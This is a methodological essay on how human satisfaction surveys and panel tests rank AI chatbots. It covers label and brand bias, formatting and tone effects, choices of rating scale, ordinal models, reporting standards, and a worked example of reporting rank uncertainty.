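In a user survey, people know which product they are rating and have usually heard something about it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested how much such expectations matter. They had 162 people each use one of six GPT or Claude models to recreate a picture, write to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Beforehand, a third of the people read a description of the model they would use, a third read about a stronger model and a third read about a weaker one.

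Before using a model, people who had read about a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who had read about a weaker one. After the three tasks, the gap had narrowed, but the first group's ratings were still higher. This resembles the beef experiment, where tasting reduced the effect of the label. The quality of people's work depended on the model they had used, and the description had no detectable effect.

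The remaining gap may understate the effect of the description. The strongest model can't be presented as a stronger one, or the weakest as a weaker one, so the people who expected a stronger model were using weaker ones on average. They still gave higher ratings. However, Morabito and colleagues tested the gap for statistical significance only before use, so chance may explain some of the gap that remained afterwards.

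The researchers didn't report whether a false description changed the order of any two models. It could change the order when the true gap is small and one brand has a much better reputation. They also argue that public leaderboards partly measure expectations, which goes further than their evidence. Votes on those leaderboards are usually blind, although some voters may recognise a model by its style.

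Authorship labels can change the order when one of the competitors is human. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), readers chose between literary passages by people and by AI. They chose the AI passages 61.5% of the time when those passages were falsely labelled as human. The reported label effect of 13.7 percentage points implies a figure of about 48% without the false labels, so the labels moved AI from roughly level to clearly ahead. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) also found that raters preferred text labelled "Human Generated" even when the label was wrong.

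A general dislike of AI matters less for a ranking of chatbots, because it lowers all the scores if every answer carries the same "AI" label. Brand names are riskier because they differ between systems. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) tested true and false brand labels, but with AI models as the judges. Claude gave its own answers 46.7% of its preference votes without labels and 60% with correct ones. People may not react to brand names the same way.

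### The order of answers and the other systems

If raters tend to choose whichever answer they see first, a test that always shows system A first will favour A. For example, if the two systems' answers are equally good but raters choose the first one 55% of the time, A wins 55% of the votes, which looks like a small but real lead. Showing A first in a random half of the comparisons removes this advantage on average, even if raters still favour the first answer.

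Votes on the French government's site Compar:IA show no sign that people favour an answer because of its position. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes in French, excluding ties, and found that the answer in position A won 49.94% of them. With so many votes, even an advantage of half a percentage point would have been obvious. This doesn't rule out a position effect elsewhere, for example when people have to listen to one long recording after another.

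The choice of competitors can change scores a great deal, because raters tend to use the whole scale even when the systems they rate are mostly good or mostly bad. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) started with ratings of 187 speech systems, including some recordings of people. They then ran new tests on the top 93, 46, 23 and 11, using recordings from the original test.

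In the test with only the top 11 systems, the worst one scored 1.28 points lower than it had among all 187, while some of the best hardly changed. Comparing good systems only with each other therefore widened the gaps between their scores and made the differences easier to detect. The original test had found 2 significant differences among these 11 systems, while the new test found 25 out of a possible 55.

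The order of the 11 systems also changed, with a rank correlation of only 0.31 between the two tests. But systems only swapped places with others they had been statistically tied with in the original test, and the two pairs with a significant difference kept their order. The experiment therefore shows a large effect on scores, but not that the competitors changed the true order.

Cooper and Yamagishi also found that the published naturalness scores of Tacotron 2 fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The listeners, sentences and software settings differed too, so the fall can't be attributed only to the other systems in each test. Still, scores from separate tests don't belong in the same ranking. Leaving obviously bad systems out of a test can also help separate the best ones.

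### Length, formatting and confident tone

The appearance of an answer can influence a vote even when the question is neutral. In 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adjusted Chatbot Arena's ranking for the length and formatting of answers and found that the order changed. The adjustment adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ + γ × d))

Here, d is the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as the amount of bold text, measured in standard deviations. The coefficient γ, estimated from the votes, measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The scores θ then show how the models compare when their answers have the same amount of bold text. In practice, the statistical model includes several features at once.

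On Compar:IA, one extra standard deviation of bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for other formatting and for which models wrote the answers. Between two otherwise equal models, the one using that much more bold text would win about 54% of the time, equivalent to a 30-point Elo lead. The estimate fell to 11% after also adjusting for length and language. One extra standard deviation of vocabulary variety was associated with 17% higher odds of winning.

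These effects are small, but adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. The site's own ranking adjusts for length and formatting by default. On 27 July 2026, turning that adjustment on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th.

These changes don't necessarily show that formatting fooled voters, because better models may also format their answers better, and the adjustment then removes some of their real advantage. Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether the adjusted rankings agreed better with tests of ability. The rank correlation with one broad measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, was 0.72 before any adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The drop from 0.72 to 0.70 could be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement in agreement.

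Whether to use a satisfaction ranking adjusted for formatting depends on how people will see the model's answers. If a website will display the bold text and lists, the formatting is part of what satisfies users, so the unadjusted ranking is relevant. The adjusted ranking deserves more weight if a company will strip out the formatting to fit its own app.

Formatting may also matter less as people get to know an answer's content. In conversations with a single question, bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning, compared with 7% in longer conversations. These figures adjust for other formatting but not for length. But people chose whether to continue, so the longer conversations may have involved different users or tasks.

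Experiments give stronger evidence on tone, because researchers can vary it while keeping the models and prompts the same. Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either cautiously or assertively. They then compared how often paid raters reported factual errors with how often the researchers found them in a smaller sample.

| Tone | Answers in which raters reported a factual error | Answers in which researchers found one |
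|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, but the researchers found them the least accurate. The researchers checked only about 50 to 60 answers per tone, so the true error rates may not have differed. But raters clearly missed far more errors when the tone was assertive. A survey could therefore rank the less accurate of two systems higher if it sounds more certain, though the experiment compared tones, not rival products.

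Not every appealing style wins votes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people chose the flattering version of an answer only about half the time, while AI judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Replacing human raters with an AI judge can therefore add a bias that the people didn't have.

### Testing the wording with a split ballot

A split-ballot experiment gives randomly chosen halves of a sample different versions of a question. Researchers calculate system A's lead over system B in each half. The difference between the two leads estimates the frame-by-system effect, or how much the wording changes A's lead.

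A lead that is statistically significant under one wording but not under another doesn't show that the wording matters. Suppose A leads by 0.30 points under one wording and by 0.10 under the other, each with a standard error of 0.10. Only the first lead is significant, but the difference between the leads is 0.20 with a standard error of √(0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.14, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

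As with a difference between two age groups, detecting a frame-by-system effect takes about four times as many raters as detecting a gap between systems of the same size. If N people rate both systems, and the difference between a person's two ratings has variance D, then

variance of the lead = D ÷ N

variance of the change in the lead = D ÷ (N/2) + D ÷ (N/2) = 4D ÷ N

Halving the number of raters doubles the variance of the lead in each half, and subtracting one lead from the other doubles it again, so the variance is four times as large. The same is true when different people rate each system. The next table uses the earlier assumptions for people who rate both systems, with 80% power.

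| Size of the effect | Raters needed to detect a gap between systems | Raters needed to detect a change in the gap between wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 31 | about 125 |
| 0.2 points | 196 | 784 |
| 0.1 points | about 785 | about 3,140 |

A complete reversal is easier to detect. If A leads by 0.2 points under one wording and trails by 0.2 under the other, the lead changes by 0.4 points, and 196 raters are enough to detect the change. Detection is difficult when a wording cancels a small lead or only just reverses it.

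A survey of 100 people is usually too small to show that its wording didn't affect the comparison. With 50 raters per version, the 95% interval for the change in A's lead between versions extends about 0.4 points either way. Even if A's lead is identical in both halves, the true change could still be larger than the lead itself. Showing that the wording changes the lead by less than 0.2 points would take an equivalence test with about 860 raters, assuming the wording has no effect.

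Asking everyone both versions would reduce the number of raters needed, but people who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent. A split ballot, in which each half of the raters sees one version, is still worth using in a small survey. Averaging A's lead over the two halves gives about the same precision as asking everyone one version, and the result no longer depends on a single choice of words.

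## Which scale and which summary score should be used?

The same answers can produce different rankings under different summary scores. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, Claude has the highest mean, DeepSeek the highest net score and ChatGPT the highest top-box share. Their net score counts only "extremely satisfied" as favourable.

| Platform | Raters | Mean (95% interval) | Net score | Top-box share |
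|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45 | 3.80 (3.50 to 4.10) | +11.1 (−7 to +29) | 24.4% (14% to 39%) |
| ChatGPT | 139 | 3.78 (3.60 to 3.97) | +8.6 (−3 to +20) | 27.3% (21% to 35%) |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 3.78 (3.51 to 4.04) | +12.5 (−2 to +27) | 17.5% (9% to 32%) |

Awan and colleagues published the intervals for the means. The other intervals use the variance formula for net scores and the Wilson interval. The following counts of answers on the scale from 1 (extremely dissatisfied) to 5 (extremely satisfied) fit the published scores and standard deviations. For ChatGPT, 12 answers of 3 and 63 answers of 4 would fit equally well.

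| Platform | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1 | 5 | 7 | 21 | 11 |
| ChatGPT | 4 | 22 | 13 | 62 | 38 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 1 | 11 | 20 | 7 |

ChatGPT has the largest share of enthusiasts but also the largest share of dissatisfied users, 19%. The top-box share counts only answers of 5, so those dissatisfied users don't count against it. DeepSeek has few enthusiasts, but only two of its 40 raters were dissatisfied, which helps its net score. The net score also treats a 3 and a 4 the same, so DeepSeek's many neutral answers don't lower it. The mean uses every answer, and it is almost the same for all three platforms.

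These leads depend on very few people. If one DeepSeek user had answered 5 instead of 4, DeepSeek would have tied with Claude on the mean. If one DeepSeek user had answered 2 instead of 3, Claude would have led on the net score.

Awan and colleagues also compared all seven platforms in a single rank-based test of whether some tend to be rated higher than others. The result was significant (p = .012), but the choice of platform explained only about 4% of the variation. The difference came mainly from Meta's Llama, which averaged 2.95 among 21 raters. None of the 21 pairs of platforms differed significantly after the Bonferroni correction. Even ChatGPT's lead over Llama (p = .004) did not meet the corrected threshold of .0024, and the p-values for comparisons among the top three platforms were all above .50.

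The tests treated each platform's raters as a separate group of people, although 82% of the respondents with complete data used at least two platforms. Comparing each person's ratings across platforms would have been more precise, but not precise enough to determine whether a gap of 0.02 points was real.

### What an average assumes

A mean treats every step on the scale as equally large, so moving someone from "dissatisfied" to "neutral" counts as much as moving them from "satisfied" to "extremely satisfied". Nothing in the answers shows that people see the steps as equal.

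In a near-tie like the one in Awan and colleagues' data, the size given to each step of the scale can change which platform leads. If the step from 4 to 5 counts double, ChatGPT leads with 4.05, ahead of Claude with 4.04 and DeepSeek with 3.95. If the step from 2 to 3 counts double instead, DeepSeek leads with 3.73, ahead of Claude with 3.67 and ChatGPT with 3.59. Both weightings keep the five answers in the same order. If one platform had more people than another at or above every answer from 2 to 5, it would lead whatever the size of the steps.

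A mean can also favour a system that most raters like less. Suppose ten people rate two systems.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Six raters | 4 | 3 |
| Four raters | 2 | 5 |
| Mean | 3.2 | 3.8 |

A would win a vote by six to four, but B has the higher mean because the four people who prefer it score the two much further apart. As in the earlier example with three prompts, the vote can mislead if the winner sometimes fails badly. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky make this point in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022). But those four people may just tend to give more extreme scores than the other six, and in that case the mean gives them extra influence for no good reason.

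Giving everyone the same scale solves this problem only if raters also agree on what the best and worst possible outputs are, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show by extending a result from economics. In machine translation, researchers can show everyone a correct and an incorrect translation, but a request for a story has no single correct answer.

Rounding can cause a reversal even with a single rater. Suppose the rater privately values both of system X's answers at 3.4, and system Y's at 2.6 and 3.6. X is better on average, 3.4 against 3.1. Rounded to whole points, X gets 3 and 3 while Y gets 3 and 4, so Y ranks higher. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that such reversals can happen only when the true gap is less than one point, as it usually is among competing systems. Most of these rounding errors cancel out, though, in a survey whose answers spread over several points.

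Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also tested ratings on stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, a model from 2020. Ninety crowdworkers rated the stories from 1 to 5 and estimated the probability that one writer was better than another. The researchers expected larger models to do better and the largest to match the human writers. The probability estimates agreed with all five of their expectations, but the ratings agreed with only two.

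This evidence against ratings is weaker than it looks. In two of the three failures, the larger model did score higher, by 0.32 and 0.24 points, but the gaps weren't significant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky rule out a shortage of raters because they calculated a power of nearly 100%. But they treated the observed gaps as the true ones, and that method can't give such high power for a gap that isn't significant. The third failure is more troubling, since people rated the human stories significantly lower than the largest model's. But the expectation of a tie came from an earlier study, which may not apply to these stories.

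### Treating answers as ordered categories

Ordinal regression avoids the assumption of equal steps. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explain the most common version, which assumes that each person has some exact level of satisfaction that researchers can't observe. Thresholds divide this hidden scale into ranges, and the person gives the answer for the range they fall in. With Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, τₖ for the threshold above answer k, and η for the system's average position,

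P(answer k) = Φ(τₖ − η) − Φ(τₖ₋₁ − η)

Setting ChatGPT's position in Awan and colleagues' data to zero puts the thresholds at −1.90, −0.89, −0.58 and 0.60. "Neutral" then covers 0.31 on the hidden scale, while "satisfied" covers 1.18, nearly four times as much. A system with a position of 0.3 would have 38% of its raters at the top of the scale, compared with 27% for ChatGPT, and 12% dissatisfied, compared with 19%.

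Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, found that treating ordinal answers as measurements can produce false alarms, missed differences and reversals, in which the group with the lower underlying average gets the higher mean rating. Averaging several questions didn't solve these problems. Every article they surveyed in three psychology journals that analysed ordinal answers had treated them as measurements.

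The ranking of two systems can reverse even when the thresholds on the hidden scale are evenly spaced, for example at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, if opinions of one system vary more than opinions of the other.

| | Hidden average | Hidden standard deviation | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4.6 | 1.5 | 4.19 |
| System B | 4.4 | 0.8 | 4.31 |

A has many delighted users, but the scale stops at 5, so their ratings can't go high enough to make up for those of A's unhappy users. Ordinal regression can detect this if the analyst lets each system have its own standard deviation. *Ordinal Models* compares the star ratings of two films, one of which led by 0.14 stars in an ordinary test but trailed by 0.20 on the hidden scale. The paper describes this example as cherry-picked, so it shows that a reversal can happen but not that reversals are common.

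The hidden average also depends on the assumption that satisfaction follows a normal curve, because the ratings can't measure how delighted people are beyond the top of the scale. A company that wants to avoid unhappy staff might reasonably choose B anyway.

The same model gives an estimate of how much precision a mean loses. Suppose a second system has answers like ChatGPT's, but shifted slightly upwards on the hidden scale. Compared with ordinal regression, detecting the shift takes about 4% more raters with mean ratings, about 8% more with Awan and colleagues' net score, and about 55% more with the top-box share. The top-box share is therefore a poor main score for a small survey, unless the researchers care mostly about enthusiasts.

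Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, found a much larger benefit from ordinal regression. In their simulations of text ratings, it was about as powerful with 50 items as an ordinary linear model was with 100. Both analyses allowed for differences between raters and between items, which may explain much of the benefit, since ordinal regression adds so little to a simple comparison of two systems. The simulated ratings also came from an ordinal model, which favours ordinal regression.

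A mean is an adequate main score for most small surveys if the researchers also publish the full distribution of answers. Ordinal regression is a useful check when answers cluster at one end of the scale or one system divides opinion more than another. Researchers should choose the main score before they see the results, because a company with three summaries to choose from can often find one that ranks its own product first.

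### How many points does a scale need?

Adding points to a scale makes only a modest difference. Rounding an opinion to the nearest point adds about 1/12, or 0.083, to the variance of the answers, which is about 8% of the total on a five-point scale where the variance is 1. An eleven-point scale over the same range has steps 2.5 times smaller, so rounding accounts for only about 1%.

The next table compares seven formats. The last column starts from the earlier example, where detecting a 0.2-point gap on a five-point scale takes 392 raters per system. The other numbers assume that hidden satisfaction follows a normal curve and that people can use the extra scale points accurately.

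| Format | What the rater does | What is lost | When most answers are good | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five points | Picks one of five labels | Differences within a point | Many ties at 4 and 5 | 392 per system |
| Seven points | Picks one of seven labels | Smaller differences | Somewhat fewer ties | About 375 per system |
| Eleven points | Picks a number from 0 to 10 | Very little | Ties at 9 and 10 | About 365 per system |
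| Slider | Moves a pointer along a line | Almost nothing | Answers bunch near the end | About 360 per system |
| Thumbs up or down | Approves or disapproves | How good or bad the answer is | Nearly everyone approves | About 565 per system if half approve, 1,050 if 90% do |
| Head-to-head choice | Picks the better of two answers | How much better it is, and whether either is good | Can separate two good answers, but may force arbitrary choices | About 310 who see both |
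| Best–worst choice | Picks the best and worst of several answers, usually four | The order of the middle two, and whether any is good | Same as head-to-head | Depends on the number of systems |

Experiments also find little difference between a seven-point scale and a slider. Belz and Kow (2011), in *Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP*, had people rate weather forecasts and picture descriptions on one or the other. The systems' mean scores on the two formats correlated at about 0.94 to 0.96. In three of four comparisons, more pairs of systems differed significantly with the slider, but only one to three more. The slider's clearest advantage was that raters strongly preferred it.

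Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in *Baby Bear*, using 100 product reviews. Ten people judged how positive each review was, using a seven-point scale, a slider or a blank line to click on. Average judgements from the seven-point scale and the slider both correlated at 0.88 with the reviewers' star ratings. The slider was the fastest, while separate scales for positive and negative feelings took longer and were less reliable. However, these people were judging someone else's opinion, which may be easier to place on a line than their own satisfaction.

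An eleven-point scale is useful only if the analysis keeps the detail. The Net Promoter Score discards most of it by sorting the answers into three groups.

Awan and colleagues warn that their five-point scale may have hidden real differences by limiting satisfied users to a narrow range of scores. That is possible, but no more than 27% of any platform's raters chose 5, so the highest-rated platforms had room to score higher. By the calculation above, an eleven-point scale would have reduced the number of raters needed by only about 7%.

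Scores clustering at the top of the scale can be a bigger problem when the task is easy. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence and for lack of repetition. Most of the repetition scores were 7, so they barely separated the systems. Ranking the summaries didn't help, probably because raters had to put equally good summaries in some order. For coherence, where scores were more spread out, ranking was more reliable than rating. So the choice between rating and ranking matters less than whether the systems differ on the quality being measured.

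### Do comparisons find more differences?

Choosing the better of two answers seems easier than deciding whether one deserves a 3 or a 4. Belz and Kow tested this in three pairs of experiments, reported in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*. In one experiment of each pair, people rated texts one at a time. In the other, they saw two texts and moved a slider towards the better one, moving it further if their preference was stronger.

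| Texts | Judgements: ratings / comparisons | Quality | Significant gaps with ratings | Significant gaps with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia introductions | 300 / 300 | Clarity | 19 of 45 | 26 of 45 |
| | | Fluency | 27 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| Weather forecasts | 484 / 1,210 | Clarity | 24 of 55 | 34 of 55 |
| | | Readability | 23 of 55 | 32 of 55 |
| Picture descriptions | 896 / 3,136 | Clarity | 7 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
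| | | Fluency | 15 of 28 | 22 of 28 |

Comparisons revealed more differences than ratings in five of six cases, but the last two pairs of experiments had far more comparisons than ratings. Only the Wikipedia experiments had equal numbers of each, and there comparisons did better on clarity and slightly worse on fluency. Agreement between raters followed the same pattern. Comparisons may therefore help most when a quality is hard to score on its own. However, each comparison requires reading two texts, which takes longer than reading one.

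Asking people only which system they prefer, and not by how much, can require more participants than asking them to rate both. In the earlier example where the same people rate both systems, detecting a 0.2-point gap takes 196 people. If they only pick a winner, it takes about 310, because a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. This assumes that people judge equally accurately either way. Picking a winner can be as efficient as rating if people notice differences side by side that they would miss when rating each answer separately.

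Best–worst choice gets more information from each screen. With four answers, picking the best and the worst settles five of the six pairs, all but the middle two. Han and colleagues cite earlier research in which it was more reliable than ratings, but also a study in which it took about 4.5 times as long as sorting items into categories. They developed a method that ranks thousands of items through repeated best–worst choices, then concluded that simple slider ratings gave similar results for much less work. Four long chatbot answers are also a lot to read before making one judgement.

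Another compromise is to collect numeric scores while showing the outputs side by side. Novikova and colleagues introduced one such method, rank-based magnitude estimation (RankME), in 2018. People see several outputs and score each relative to a reference. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019) describes a version in which the reference is worth 100 and people can give each of three outputs any number from 0 to 999. An output that seems twice as good as the reference gets 200.

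*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) used RankME to compare 21 systems and reports that RankME made ratings significantly more consistent than other methods did. Combining it with an algorithm that updates each system's score after every comparison also reduced the number of judgements needed without changing the final ranking. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky object that one arbitrary reference doesn't guarantee that different people's numbers mean the same thing. RankME is still attractive for a small panel because it records how large a preference is.

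### When ratings and choices disagree

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single chatbot answers and, separately, choices between pairs of the same answers, with ties allowed. They then checked whether people chose the higher-rated answer.

| Result for a pair of answers | Share of 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
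| Winner in one format, tie in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues emphasise that ratings and choices disagreed on about 60% of pairs. Most of these disagreements involved a tie, and only 14.2% of pairs had opposite winners. But agreement was still poor at 41% of pairs, not far above the roughly 33% expected if the ratings and choices were unrelated.

Ordinary disagreement between people explains some of this. Even when everyone used the choice format, a fourth person's verdict agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with a tie on just one side counted as half an agreement. The pairs with inconsistent results were also closer in quality. Still, the format seems to have affected what people valued. In one case, people choosing between two answers preferred the denser one because the other was dull, while people rating the same answers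 marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

The format also affected a comparison between two versions of Alpaca-7B, a small and now outdated model. Each version generated 64 answers per prompt and used an automated scorer to pick the best one. One version's scorer was trained on ratings and the other's on choices. People judged both versions against an older OpenAI model.

When people chose directly between answers, the version trained on choices won 45.1% of comparisons and the version trained on ratings won 39.2%. When people rated the answers instead, the version trained on ratings led by 0.7 percentage points, a shift of 6.6 points between the two. If each win rate rests on 553 independent verdicts, one for each prompt, that shift is only about 1.6 standard errors. Bansal and colleagues saw a similar pattern with an AI judge, so the effect may be real, but the human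 results alone don't establish it.

### Is it good enough, or is it better?

Unlike win rates, ratings can show whether any of the systems is worth using. A mean of 2 out of 5 for every system would be a clear warning, as would a high share of dissatisfied users. A company should therefore collect ratings if it has an acceptable level of satisfaction in mind or wants to track a product over time.

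Comparisons suit a buyer who has to pick one of several acceptable systems. They remove the effect of some raters being more lenient than others. In Belz and Kow's weather experiments, differences between raters had a significant effect on the ratings but not on the comparisons. Having the same people rate every system also removes the effect of leniency, but comparisons have two further advantages: they need no assumption about the size of the steps on the rating scale, and they can separate two answers that would both get a 5.

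According to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, the annual WMT machine translation competition relied on comparisons between translations until 2016, when a trial of ratings from 0 to 100 produced very similar rankings. It switched to ratings the following year because they also measured how good each translation was. The two methods may agree less closely in chatbot surveys, since most chatbot requests have no reference answer to guide the ratings.

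In a survey of a product's own users, ratings are often the only option, because many people have used just one of the products. A panel test can collect both ratings and choices by having each person rate two answers and then pick one. The choice helps when the two ratings are equal, as they were for 41% of pairs in Bansal and colleagues' data. Asking for the choice first in a random half of the cases would show whether rating the answers influences it.

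## How should the uncertainty of a ranking be reported?

Readers of a satisfaction ranking need to know which systems the survey could tell apart, which ranks each system could plausibly hold, and which respondents rated which systems. Existing standards cover recruitment, question wording and sample size thoroughly, but few cover how the systems are ranked.

### What the standards require

The main standards for speech come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), known as P.800, covers laboratory tests and is still in force. *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021), or P.808, covers tests with online raters who listen on their own equipment. ITU describes these tests as complementary to laboratory ones. *Mean opinion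 score interpretation and reporting* (2016) is also in force and, according to ITU, describes the minimum information that should accompany a mean opinion score.

Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, released free software for P.808 tests, which reports the mean, standard deviation, number of valid votes and 95% confidence interval for each system. To check that results were repeatable, they tested four programs that remove background noise from speech on five separate days, with about 89 new raters each day. The first-place and last-place programs were the same every day. The middle two were never more than 0.03 points apart. Each was ahead on two days, and they tied on the other. Reporting these two as tied for second would have been right on all five days, whereas a strict ranking would have changed between days.

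The scores of all the programs also drifted up or down together between days. When Naderi and Cutler subtracted the score of the unprocessed recordings, the intraclass correlation between days rose from 0.72 to 0.91. Researchers who plan to repeat a survey can do the same by including one unchanging system each time and reporting the other systems' scores relative to its score.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) has detailed rules for surveys, which its members last amended in June 2026. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), researchers who release a result must also disclose:

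- the sponsor
- the exact question, and anything before it that might influence the answers
- the population, and how they recruited and paid people
- the dates and the number of completed interviews
- the weighting, and any checks they used to exclude people
- any use of AI to collect or process the data.

Researchers also shouldn't call AI-generated answers a "survey". AAPOR's *Standards and Ethics* (2026) lists further details that researchers must give within 30 days to anyone who asks, such as how a panel recruits and keeps its members.

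AAPOR's rules on precision depend on how people joined the sample. For random samples, researchers must report the sampling error and say whether they adjusted it for the design effect. For opt-in samples, which include many paid online panels, they may report a measure of precision only if they describe in detail the statistical model behind it. Otherwise, they must state that the sample was not random and that they provide no such measure. Researchers can therefore publish intervals for a small panel test, but they must explain what the intervals cover.

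AAPOR's code doesn't include recommendations about analysis, so a pollster could follow every rule in it and still publish a numbered list of products that are statistically tied.

Researchers can record how they ran a test of computer-generated text with human raters in the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a standard form introduced in 2021. The latest version, *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025), has clearer questions and an online form.

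The annual WMT translation campaigns come closest to a standard for reporting rankings. The organisers sort systems by average score and group them into clusters, starting a new cluster only where every system above is significantly better than every system below. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on 60 systems. Human annotators, most of them professionals, judged translations for half of the 30 language pairs. For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every system except obviously broken ones, and to publish no preliminary ranking based on automated scores. WMT also releases its raw data, so outsiders can check the results. *In the Blind* (2026) recalculates one entrant's results from the 2026 release, which has 102,060 annotation items on 48 systems.

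Public voting sites set their own rules, such as the overlap test behind Arena's rank spread.

### How often do researchers report uncertainty?

The 16% figure that Arawjo cites for AI benchmarks comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), which reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from papers published between 2018 and 2024. The figure mostly describes automated tests, since only 13.0% of the benchmarks used human ratings.

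Evidence about tests with human raters mostly concerns omissions other than uncertainty. For example, most of the speech papers that Chiang and colleagues checked left out the instructions given to raters. *HEDS 3.0*, which contains instructions for a datasheet on human evaluations, mentions extreme cases in which researchers reported no details. Journals can enforce better reporting, as *Public Opinion Quarterly* does by requiring every article to include an appendix based on the template *AAPOR-Required Disclosure Elements*.

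No one seems to have made a comparable count for published satisfaction surveys, and recent surveys of AI assistants vary a lot in what they report. Awan and colleagues published the number of raters and an interval for each platform, while ACSI and the press reports of YouGov's British satisfaction scores gave neither.

Epoch AI's analysis of how many Americans use Claude is a good model for reporting uncertainty. It gives the sample size, dates and exclusions for each wave, explains the weighting and puts an interval around every estimate. It also includes a check that weakens its finding that Claude was the only service whose use rose significantly over the three waves (p = 0.045 in a one-sided test). After a correction for ten tests, no service had a significant trend. Epoch AI still relies on the uncorrected result because it had specified the test for Claude in advance, but readers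 who prefer the correction have the information to disagree.

### A worked example

Imagine a panel test of five invented assistants: Aster, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm. Forty people rate all five assistants' answers to the same 20 prompts from 1 to 5, without seeing the names. Each assistant gets 800 ratings. Many websites would publish the result like this:

1. Aster 4.1
2. Birch 4.0
3. Cedar 3.9
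4. Dogwood 3.6
5. Elm 3.1

All five scores are correct, but the list doesn't show that the evidence is strong for Elm's last place and weak for Aster's first place.

1. Fix the question, the main score and the rules for excluding raters before collecting data. Here the main score is the mean. Researchers can use the datasheet for this, since ReproGen's *Human Evaluation Datasheet*, an earlier version of the form, already had an option for preregistration.
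2. Compare the assistants within raters and prompts, so that leniency and item difficulty cancel out. On average, Aster leads Birch by 0.12 points, Cedar by 0.22, Dogwood by 0.48 and Elm by 1.02.
3. Allow for chance in the choice of both raters and prompts. If the variances are the ones used earlier (0.07 for taste, 0.2 for differences between prompts and 0.64 for noise), the standard error of a gap is √(2 × (0.07 ÷ 40 + 0.2 ÷ 20 + 0.64 ÷ 800)) = 0.16.
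4. Correct for the number of comparisons. Five assistants form ten pairs, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.73, so a gap must exceed 0.43 points. Five pairs pass: Aster is better than Dogwood, and all four others are better than Elm.
5. Work out the rank intervals from these five results. Aster's runs from 1 to 3, Birch's and Cedar's from 1 to 4, and Dogwood's from 2 to 4. Elm is fifth.
6. Repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices, such as different exclusions or another summary score, and report what changes.

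The third step makes the largest difference here. If the researchers had resampled only the raters, the same 20 prompts would have appeared in every resample, and the standard error would have been 0.07. Eight of the ten pairs would then have passed the corrected test, but those results would not necessarily hold for other prompts. The researchers could have reduced the true standard error to about 0.07 by giving each rater a different set of 20 prompts.

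A bootstrap that resamples raters and prompts together is simple to program, but its intervals tend to be slightly too wide because it counts the residual noise more than once. With only 20 prompts, a statistical model with terms for raters and prompts is safer, because the bootstrap is unreliable in small samples.

Researchers who report p-values instead of intervals can use Shaffer's correction, one of two that Arawjo's software applies. It improves on Holm's correction by ruling out impossible combinations of ties. If any two of the five assistants differ, at most six of the other nine pairs can be tied, which happens when four assistants are at the same level. The second-smallest p-value therefore has to be below 5% ÷ 6, instead of the 5% ÷ 9 that Holm's correction requires. In this example, both corrections find the same five differences as the intervals.

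The sensitivity checks confirm that Aster's first place is fragile. Restoring the three people excluded for failing both attention checks only cuts Aster's lead over Dogwood from 0.48 to 0.45 points, and the same five pairs still pass. But Birch has the highest top-box share, 41% against Aster's 38%, so using that as the main score would have put Birch first. Dropping the three prompts that favoured Aster most also puts Birch first. Elm stays last in every version.

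### What to publish

A sound report states its conclusion in words before any table. For this test, the conclusion could be "Aster, Birch or Cedar could be the best of the five. Dogwood scored below Aster, and Elm was clearly last." The table would follow, with the models grouped into tiers based on WMT's rule.

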